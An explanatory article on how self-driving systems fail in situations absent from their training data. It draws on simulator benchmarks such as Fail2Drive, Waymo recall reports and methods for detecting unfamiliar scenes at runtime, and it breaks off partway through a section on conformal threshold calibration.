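# How self-driving vehicles handle situations they were not trained on

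## What a self-driving system does and what counts as an unknown situation

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive without a person supervising it. The part that does the driving is the automated driving system, which ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Developers build much of this system with machine learning, fitting neural networks to recordings of human drivers and to simulated traffic. On the road, the vehicle can still meet scenes that neither the recordings nor the simulations contain, such as a lane full of hay bales or a painted-over stop sign. Human drivers handle most of these scenes using general knowledge of the world. Whether a driving system can handle them depends largely on how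 it turns sensor data into movement.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually split the driving task into stages. In the classical arrangement described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a perception module uses sensor data, typically from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder), to find and classify the objects around the vehicle, estimate their positions and speeds, and mark the drivable surface. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning module then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

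Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. Perception outputs a cyclist 30 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second, and a stationary van beyond. Prediction assigns a high probability to the cyclist swinging out around the van. Planning slows the car to leave room, and control applies the brake. The system repeats these steps with new sensor data many times during the manoeuvre.

A modular system keeps these stages as separate pieces of software. Engineers can debug or replace one piece without touching the others, and a wrong output is fairly easy to trace to its source. But a mistake in an early stage passes down to all later ones, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls error propagation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have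 little to do with good planning, and that the planner may receive delayed or simplified summaries that omit detail from the sensor data. This matters a good deal in unfamiliar scenes. If the perception module can only output "car", "pedestrian", "cyclist" and a few dozen other classes, a mattress on the road may reach the planner under the wrong label or not at all.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with a neural network that developers train to turn sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes two main ways to train it. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce what an expert driver did in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, it drives, usually in simulation, and a scoring rule rewards good outcomes. An early imitation model called CIL mapped a camera image,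 measurements from the car and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. It needed the command because the same image of a junction can require different steering depending on the route.

Few current end-to-end models lack internal structure. UniAD, a 2023 model that many later ones follow, still detects and tracks objects, builds a map and predicts motion, but its developers trained all of these parts to improve the final plan. Guan and colleagues therefore define a system as end-to-end if the driving objective shapes its intermediate steps, although the term is commonly taken to mean that a system has no such steps.

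Joint training removes some of the losses at the interfaces, but when a jointly trained model fails, engineers may struggle to find the part responsible. Guan and colleagues also warn of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy cue, such as the car's current speed, and underuses the camera images. Unknown situations are a problem for both designs, because modern modular systems also contain trained networks, especially in perception.

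### Who must act when the system cannot

Manufacturers design each system to work in a limited set of road, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two short examples, one of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and another of a feature for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving requires more detail, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. A manufacturer must describe the geographic limits, road types, surface conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, traffic and other road users that the system can expect.

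What happens at the edge of the domain depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering association, defines these levels in its standard J3016, which sorts driving features from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the person is still the driver. A Level 2 feature may steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to supervise continually and step in when needed, so the driver is responsible for handling a strange scene from the start. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, and the levels differ mainly in who provides the fallback, the response when the system can no longer drive as intended.

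At Level 3, a person in the vehicle may look away from the road but must take over on request. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* reports that this person may get at least a few seconds to prepare. At Level 4, the system must handle the problem itself and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. A Level 5 system must do the same on every road and in all conditions that a human driver could manage. The latest edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), states more plainly than before that Level 3 needs a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, while Level 4 does not need one to mitigate risk.

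A system that can do all the driving may still need a person for the fallback. In an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016) explained that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that the ability to perform one does not imply the ability to perform the other. For example, a car that keeps its lane well on a motorway may be unable to find a safe place to stop once a camera fails.

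### Leaving the training data

The training distribution describes which situations a model saw in training and how often. Let p_train(x) be the frequency of situation x in the training data, and p_road(x) its frequency where the vehicle drives. Distribution shift means that p_train and p_road differ. A situation is out-of-distribution when p_train(x) is close to zero or, more loosely, when the training data contains nothing much like it.

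Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a useful model has to handle scenes that differ from its training data. A situation counts as unknown when it differs from that data in a way that affects the right action or the model's output. This section separates four kinds of difference because they break different parts of the system.

Fog is the standard example of altered appearance. The road, cars and rules are of the same kind as in the training data, but contrast drops and distant objects fade. Sensor noise, such as that caused by dirt on a lens or rain scattering a lidar beam, also belongs in this category. These changes degrade the system's input, which may cause errors in any later stage of processing.

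*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a set of test routes for the driving simulator CARLA, tests how models handle unfamiliar objects by replacing crossing pedestrians with animals. The correct response is to brake, as the model already does for people. The test checks whether the model learned to brake for anything crossing its path or only for human shapes.

In other scenes, the vehicle encounters familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. Parked cars are common, but one standing at right angles to the kerb with its bonnet in the lane may not resemble anything in the training data. A model can also make the opposite error and treat a new situation as a familiar one. *Fail2Drive* has routes with a construction cone in the neighbouring lane, where it should not affect how the vehicle drives. A model that has learned to link cones with lane changes may swerve anyway.

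The last kind of scene requires an unfamiliar action. In one group of routes, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The car should stop and wait, but standard CARLA driving data rarely show this because recorded scenarios nearly always have a way through. A model might identify every truck correctly and still plan to drive on, so better perception would not fix this problem.

These kinds overlap. A flooded underpass, for example, belongs to at least two. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead sort their scenarios by whether the vehicle should keep going, steer around something, brake for it, or do something it has rarely practised.

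Shift can also come from the model's own driving. A human expert keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre too far left. Even on an ordinary street, a model that imitates the expert can make a small error, reach a position that is rare in its data, make a larger error there, and end up off the road. Guan and colleagues describe a 2019 remedy, ChauffeurNet, whose developers added artificial disturbances to the training data so that the data also included examples of recovery.

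### Unfamiliar is not the same as out of bounds

A manufacturer declares a system's operational design domain in terms such as place, speed and weather. The domain may not match what the system has learned, because the training distribution is whatever the collected data happen to contain.

A Level 4 taxi might have a domain limited to the centre of one city, by day, in dry weather. If a film crew lays a fake tram track across a junction on a sunny afternoon and parks two carriages on it, the scene may meet every condition of the domain and still resemble nothing in the training data. The developer may also have recorded thousands of hours of wet roads and trained the system on all of them. Rain is still outside the domain because the developer has not yet finished the tests that would justify driving in it without a person.

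The taxi in the rain is easier to handle because a rain sensor or a weather service can detect the change, and the system has a rule for it. There is no such sensor for the film set. In SAE International's standard, the 2016 definition of the fallback lists two triggers, a system failure that affects driving and an exit from the operational design domain, and the 2021 edition uses the same two to illustrate the Level 3 fallback. On a plain reading, neither trigger covers a strange scene on a permitted street when all the hardware is working, so the standard has a gap here too. Dealing with the scene is then part of the ordinary driving task, which includes detecting and responding to objects and events. A system that hands over or stops only on those two triggers would keep driving.

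### The long tail

Traffic produces so many kinds of rare events that together they are common enough to matter. Engineers call this the long tail. In *The next generation of driverless cars will have to think*, Hao (2026) gives examples such as a temporary lane closure that contradicts the road markings and an emergency vehicle coming from an unexpected direction. He says such events account for a disproportionate share of the risk, but gives no figure. Training data can still include some rare events. Another of his examples, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, is likely to appear in any large set of recordings.

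Driving and recording more miles reduces the number of situations a fleet has not met, but with diminishing returns. Suppose each kind of event i occurs independently at an average rate of λ_i per mile. The chance that a fleet has not yet met kind i after n miles is e^(−λ_i n). The rate at which the fleet meets new kinds is therefore the sum of λ_i e^(−λ_i n) over all kinds. Each term shrinks as n grows, but the terms for very rare kinds stay nearly constant for a long time.

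A fleet can keep meeting new kinds of event even after many miles of driving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 kinds of event that each occur once in 10,000 miles, 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 million miles, and a million kinds that each occur once in 10 billion miles. At first, the fleet meets a new kind about every 90 miles. After 100,000 miles, it has seen practically all of the most common group and meets a new kind about every 900 miles. After 100 million miles, it has seen practically all of the middle group too, and meets a new kind roughly every 10,000 miles. If it covers 100,000 miles a day, it still meets about ten new kinds every day.

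The sum stays above zero for any finite distance. Real traffic probably produces more unseen events than the formula predicts, because new kinds of events keep appearing. For example, a recording from 2010 contains no rental e-scooters. The number of kinds still unseen has to be estimated statistically. Encountering an event once also doesn't mean that a network has learned to handle it, because a single example among millions may barely change what the network does.

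### Testing with a recording and testing with consequences

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded sensor data and outputs a plan, which the tester compares with what the human driver did next. A common score is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds. Such tests are cheap and repeatable. But the model's plan never moves the car, so its mistakes do not carry over into the next frame, and the drift out of the lane described above cannot occur. The score also counts any difference from the driver's choice as an error. If the driver passed a stopped lorry and the model would have waited behind it, the model scores worse, even though its plan may have been just as safe.

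In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a road, the model's actions change what happens next, so the tester can see whether the vehicle recovers from an error, yields or collides. In simulation, the images and the other drivers may be unrealistic, results vary between runs, and the tests require a lot of computing. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real sensor recordings, is a compromise that scores how a plan would have turned out, but the surrounding traffic does not react to the plan.

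To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester has to compare a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar routes, because a low score on unfamiliar routes alone could mean that the model drives badly everywhere. *Fail2Drive* runs closed-loop tests on 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share location, traffic and goal, and differ only in the unfamiliar element. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a driving model that also processes language, gives the percentage change in score as 100 × (M_gen − M_ID) / M_ID, where M_ID is the score on the familiar route and M_gen the score on the altered one. A model that succeeds on 80% of the familiar routes and 60% of the altered ones gets −25%.

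### What an unfamiliar scene requires of the vehicle

A car approaching the road full of hay bales at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second. The system first has to detect that the scene is unusual, which is not automatic because a typical driving network outputs a trajectory for any input. Within a fraction of a second, it then has to plan under uncertainty, choosing a speed and path that remain acceptable if its interpretation of the scene is wrong. Slowing down gives it more time to work out whether the bales are about to move, whether there is a way around them, and whether somebody is waving traffic back. The vehicle can then adapt, perhaps by turning round, and over weeks its developer can adapt the model by adding the scene to the training data. If none of this yields a safe way on, the vehicle has to fall back by stopping where it does least harm or getting advice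 from a person elsewhere. This fallback has to be available from the start, because any of the earlier steps can fail while the car is still moving.

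## How driving systems fail in unfamiliar situations

In an unfamiliar scene, a self-driving vehicle can fail at perception, interpretation or action. In a perception failure, it does not detect or recognise something in the road. In an interpretation failure, it detects the thing but misjudges what it will do or which rule applies. In an action failure, it has the information it needs but chooses the wrong speed or path. Developers need to know which failure occurred because each requires a different fix. Simulators provide the most detailed evidence because testers can change one thing in a scene and run it again. Evidence from public roads is less detailed, although recall reports from the robotaxi company Waymo describe some failures thoroughly enough to classify them.

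### How *Fail2Drive* scores a model

*Fail2Drive*, published by Gerstenecker and colleagues in April 2026, pairs 100 familiar routes with 100 altered ones. All of them lie in one CARLA map of about 100 square kilometres, with housing, industry and countryside. The routes average 219 metres, long enough for only one event, so each failure has few possible causes. The familiar routes use standard CARLA traffic situations or plain driving, and the changes in the altered routes come from 17 new classes of scenario. Entrants may not train on the new scenarios, though their models may already know about zebras or hay bales from general image and text data.

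The benchmark uses two standard scores, for which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formulas. The driving score takes the percentage of each route that the car completed, multiplies it by a penalty factor for every infraction, and averages the results over n routes:

DS = (1/n) × Σ_i (RC_i × Π_j p_ij)

Here RC_i is the percentage of route i completed, and p_ij is the penalty factor for the j-th infraction on that route. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle scores 60, or 42 if it also runs a red light. The success rate, SR, is the percentage of routes completed with no infractions, so both runs count as failures.

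Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is closer to the lower score and is zero if either score is zero. They follow the rules of Bench2Drive, an earlier CARLA benchmark. Under those rules, slow driving is recorded separately and the time limit is relaxed, so cautious driving lowers a car's score only slightly.

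### How much the models lost

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. The last row of the table shows the results for a rule-based program that reads the simulator's own data. They extended this program by hand to handle the new scenarios.

| Model | Main input | Success rate, familiar routes | Success rate, altered routes | Relative change in success rate | Relative change in harmonic mean |
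|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
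| Rule-based program | Simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

All seven learned models did worse on the altered routes. Their success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The driving score fell by only about 9% on the same routes, because a car that collides once but still finishes keeps at least half its points.

The rule-based program shows that a car can complete nearly all the altered routes, but comparing it with the learned models is unfair because its developers wrote it with these scenarios in mind. PlanT 2.0's results are more informative because the simulator gives it the true position of every object, so poor detection cannot explain its performance drop, the largest in the table. SimLingo builds on a model pretrained on images and text, but this broad pretraining did not prevent a drop almost as large.

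The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues examined these differences in the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Relative changes mean little for models with low scores. UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84% on the routes that require steering around something, but only to 13. Among the four strong models, the harmonic mean fell by about 4% where the new element should have made no difference, 7.2% where the car had to brake for something unfamiliar, 33.6% where it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and 53.6% on the behavioural routes, which require something the models had rarely practised.

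### Roads with no way through

In one behavioural class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the road. The simulator removes them after 60 seconds, so a car that stops and waits can still get full marks. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% in this class, although it received the exact position of every obstacle. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but it did not stop reliably either. In one run, it detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to continue at full speed.

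In another class of scenarios, a large wall stands across the road, and in four of five cases it carries a full-size picture of a road. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the harmonic mean fell from about 100 to zero for all four models, so none completed a wall route without an infraction. In one run, SimLingo followed the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. In another run, it tried to change lanes to get past the wall and hit it.

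The picture of a road on the wall can explain only part of this result. TransFuser++ also drove on, even though it uses lidar, which measures distance and so can detect a wall with a photograph on it. The models also failed at the wall that had no road on it.

In a third class of scenarios, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead. The car should follow them slowly or overtake with enough room. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and the car collided in 87% of cases. SimLingo can also describe the scene in words, and on these routes it often described a car or cyclist that was not there. It slowed down, as it would behind a vehicle, but came too close when the pedestrians paused.

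Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models kept to memorised patterns, usually lane-following, when they should have stopped or waited. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the altered routes are harder as well as unfamiliar. In all three classes, the familiar route has no event on it, so the car only has to follow the road. Some of the drop in performance would probably remain even if the models had practised the altered routes. The extra difficulty can hardly explain the drop at the wall, though, where the car only has to stop and wait.

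### Cues that stand in for obstacles

Results on the steering routes suggest that the models may have driven on because they did not recognize unfamiliar objects as obstacles. In one class of these routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the lane with objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles. TransFuser++ reached a harmonic mean of 22.8, and the other three models scored between 11 and 12. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model drew no box around it. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar graphic style probably did not cause the failures.

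When the testers removed the main warning sign from a construction site but left the rest in place, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to zero. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones but kept the sign. Each model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a cue that accompanied obstacles in training, rather than to the obstacle itself. PlanT 2.0 also swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone often stands.

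Cues also affected how the models responded to other road users. In standard CARLA scenarios, only emergency vehicles take another car's right of way. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD generalised from pedestrians to animals only to the extent that their shapes matched. They were more likely to respond correctly to animals with upright, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles, which they frequently ignored or misclassified.

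A lower score does not always reflect a dangerous error. SimLingo's infractions at stop signs rose from 6% to 33% when snow or stickers covered part of the sign. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and regard good results in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness. They tested research models, most of which learned to drive from a small set of CARLA scenes. A robotaxi company's recordings are far more varied, so the percentages are not an estimate of how often a robotaxi would fail. But any model that learns from examples, simulated or real, can come to rely on a cue that usually accompanies an obstacle.

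### When stopping costs points

The driving score can reward the wrong choice, as Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby showed in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), a November follow-up to *Fail2Drive*. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a CARLA road and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car was 1.84 metres wide, and they counted any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. Four of the gaps were below that limit, and each system drove each of these with three traffic seeds, for a total of 12 runs.

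TransFuser++, the rule-based program and TFv6, another learned model, stopped in all 12 of these runs. HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo and a model called BridgeDrive hit the parked cars every time. SimLingo still averaged 52.2 points on the blocked widths, while the three systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because a car that stops does not complete its route. Over all 12 widths, the rule-based program had the lowest driving score of the seven systems tested.

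*Fail2Drive* is less exposed to this problem because its blocked roads reopen after a minute and its success rate counts any collision as a failure. However, the new results qualify its conclusion about lane-following. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD can evidently stop when there is no way through, at least when parked cars block the road. Parked cars are among the most common obstacles in CARLA, so the models may have learned to stop, but only for familiar cues.

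Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which averages how often a system passes cleanly when there is room and how often it stops when there is not. A car that always stops scores 0.5. The rule-based program averaged 0.74 across the scenario families that included blocked passages or gaps too short to use, while TFv6, the best learned model, averaged 0.60. Even the models that stopped at the closed gap rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic before turning left.

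*Fail2Drive* also reports a weakness in the rule-based program it uses to check that new scenarios are solvable. When a vending machine jutted into the lane, the program hit it in every run, although there was always room to pass.

### Collisions with vehicles the model had detected

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often detection was at fault in two end-to-end models, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. It used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that reconstructs real recorded streets as realistic images and adds a vehicle on a collision course. The vehicle may be stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side.

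DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a collision, and SparseDrive had detected it in 95.8%. A vehicle counted as detected if the model had found it at least half the time at distances between 5 and 35 metres.

The result changed little when Seyam and colleagues varied the threshold between 30% and 70% of the time. DiffusionDrive's figure stayed between 89.3% and 97.8%, and SparseDrive's between 92.5% and 97.0%. Detection improved within 15 metres, so the models did not lose track of the vehicle as it came closer. DiffusionDrive detected vehicles approaching from the side most reliably, but collided with them in half of the runs. In runs with stationary vehicles, it detected the vehicle and still collided in only 6.8%.

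Seyam and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to planning. Their retraining experiment supports this: when they retrained only the planning layers, on 50 generated scenes per model, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. But the 95.9% figure comes from a test that shows only that the model had located the vehicle. The test does not distinguish a model that wrongly predicted an oncoming car would stay in its lane from one that predicted the car's path correctly and failed to brake, so the figure covers failures of interpretation as well as action.

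The figure also does not apply to objects that a model has never encountered. The threats in NeuroNCAP were vehicles, which are very common in any driving data, although the models had rarely encountered one about to hit them. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time. With unfamiliar objects, detection can fail first, as it did when TransFuser++ drew no box around a visible obstacle in *Fail2Drive*.

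Better detection would not be enough for such objects either. PlanT 2.0 scored only 11.7 on the same class of obstacles, even though it was given every object's position.

### Floods and construction zones

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns all the cars it recalls, so its recalls consist of software updates or limits on where the cars drive. The vehicle count in each report includes every car with the affected software and is much larger than the number that showed the defect.

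On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that floodwater from a creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

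Perception worked in the 20 April case. The system may have been unsure how deep the water was, but that uncertainty was a reason to stop, so this was mainly a failure of action. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from more places and conditions where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy narrows the operational design domain but does not change how the cars respond to water. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and the regulator required an amended report describing it.

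Failures in freeway construction zones were less uniform. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version submitted on 2 July, covers 3,871 vehicles. It describes cars in Phoenix failing to recognise ramp-closure signs and driving past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

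The Phoenix events look like perception failures, although it is unclear from the report whether the system missed the signs or detected them without connecting them to the closed ramp. In the Bay Area, the second cause is a failure of action, because the system ranked two dangers in the wrong order. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger describes a car speeding up among construction signs and flashing lights in May.

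Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events. It began updating its software on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that still enter a zone.

### Stopped school buses

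Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles and traces the behaviour to how two parts of the software interacted.

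Waymo's system already had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified its own car as an obstruction to the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, so the first error was in interpreting the situation. The system also ranked its rules wrongly, and Waymo corrected the ranking so that waiting for the bus takes precedence.

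Stopped school buses are common, so this recall is weaker evidence about rare scenes than the others. But it shows that unfamiliar inputs can also come from within the software. An older rule received updated predictions and then applied in a situation where it had not caused this behaviour before.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and said that the sensors and the functions for avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the school buses. It updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. However, school officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least five illegal passes after Waymo had told them about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

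A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The update may therefore have removed only one of several causes of the failure. The incident that prompted NHTSA's 2025 investigation, for instance, involved a car approaching from a side street at right angles to the bus.

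### Recalls after the repairs

The freeway problem also returned. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo filed a further recall on 19 November 2026, covering 4,488 vehicles. Eight of its cars had entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, where cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closure. Waymo restricted the system's scope of operation on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work area on 9 November. None of the 11 events caused a collision or injury.

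California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix. The summer update had targeted closely related behaviour, so either it missed some of the ways a lane can be closed or later changes undid part of it, but the published accounts do not establish which.

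Waymo filed a second recall the same day over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, one of its cars recognised an officer's signal to stop and halted at a junction. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo traced the crash to software that did not reliably retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. Waymo finished deploying a fix on 6 November.

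## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

A driving network plans a path even when the scene is unlike its training data, such as a road full of hay bales. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks during the drive whether to trust the network. Its alarm can make the car slow down before anyone has identified the unfamiliar object. A useful monitor has to raise the alarm early and avoid false alarms on ordinary streets, and published tests show that doing both is hard.

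### From camera frame to alarm

A monitor takes an input, such as a camera frame, the features that the driving network computes from the frame, or the planned path. It reduces this input to a single score s, which should be higher for scenes unlike the training data, and compares s with a threshold τ that engineers set before the drive. If s exceeds τ, the monitor raises an alarm, and the vehicle slows down, switches to a more cautious planner or begins its fallback.

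Suppose that ordinary streets score between 2 and 6, τ is 8, and the camera delivers ten frames a second. As the car nears the bales, the scores rise to 7, 9, 11 and 12. A monitor that needs only one frame above τ raises the alarm at the frame that scores 9. If it needs three such frames in a row, it raises the alarm 0.2 seconds later, and a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 3 metres in that time. The longer wait prevents a false alarm when glare spoils a single frame.

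The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar scenes that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar scenes that do. Raising the alarm threshold τ lowers both. Researchers often summarise how well a score performs across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance.

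Some changes happen too slowly to show in a single frame. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring data over several time-frames to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and gradual ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. Dirt building up on a car's lens over a week is another gradual change.

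### Five common scores

Several scores use the output of a classifier. For each of its classes k, the network computes a number z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax score is 1 − max_k p_k, or one minus the network's confidence in its top class. It rises when the network splits its probability among several classes, for example when a shape in the fog could be a cyclist or a pedestrian. It often misses new objects, because the probabilities must add up to 100% over the known classes. A network without a class for mattresses may label one "car" with 98% confidence.

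In USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025), Eren Aydemir of the truck maker Ford Otosan describes networks as overconfident even when they are wrong, especially in fog or poor light, or when something hides part of an object. His team tried temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, and found the gain "quite limited".

The energy score also uses the logits, but keeps information that the softmax discards:

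E = −T × log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant, often 1, and higher energy means a less familiar input. An object with logits 12, 4 and 3 and another with logits 4, −4 and −5 both have a softmax confidence above 99.9%, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are about −12 and −4, which marks the second object as less familiar. Energy therefore detects objects that produce weak evidence for every class, but not an object that strongly resembles the wrong class, such as a pedestrian printed on a van.

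The Mahalanobis distance works on the network's internal features instead. Let f be the feature vector of the new image, and μ and C the mean and covariance of the feature vectors in the training data:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ)

One way to detect an unfamiliar image is to measure how far its features lie from the training average, in units of their usual spread. If one feature normally varies by 10 and another by 1, a change of 5 is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. The distance responds to changes in overall appearance, such as snow or an unusual camera image. It can miss a new arrangement of ordinary things, and it can also flag a harmless sunset as unfamiliar.

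Ensemble disagreement requires M networks, trained separately on the same task. If y_m is the output of network m and ȳ is their average, the score is:

U = (1/M) × Σ_m ‖y_m − ȳ‖²

Training pushes the networks in an ensemble towards the same answer on familiar scenes but leaves them free to differ elsewhere, so a score that measures their disagreement catches gaps in the training data. The score misses errors that all the networks share. For example, if every network has learned to change lanes when it sees a cone, they will agree even when changing lanes is wrong. A planner can also use the networks' separate outputs to choose a cautious path.

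Running many networks takes a lot of computation, so Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network several times with different internal units switched off at random. Aydemir's team used five passes per image and sent the images with the most disagreement back for training, which raised accuracy by 3%. That result supports using the method to select training data, but it doesn't show how well the method would warn of unfamiliar situations on the road.

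An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image x and then rebuilds it as x̂. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², can serve as a score for how unfamiliar the image is. An autoencoder trained on clear roads tends to rebuild unusual textures and shapes badly, so the error rises. But the error can stay low if an unusual object is small, because it affects few pixels, or if familiar objects are arranged strangely, because the autoencoder may still rebuild them quite well.

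A high AUROC for any of these scores can be an artifact of the test data. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an image-anomaly detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and its AUROC was close to 100%. But the clean and damaged images came from different datasets, with different cameras and locations. The researchers concluded that the detector had learned to distinguish the recording conditions. It also raised false alarms at lane markings.

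### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Engineers could choose τ by eye, but conformal calibration sets it with a guarantee on false alarms. They first collect scores from n ordinary drives that they did not use to train the model, and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is then the k-th smallest calibration score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

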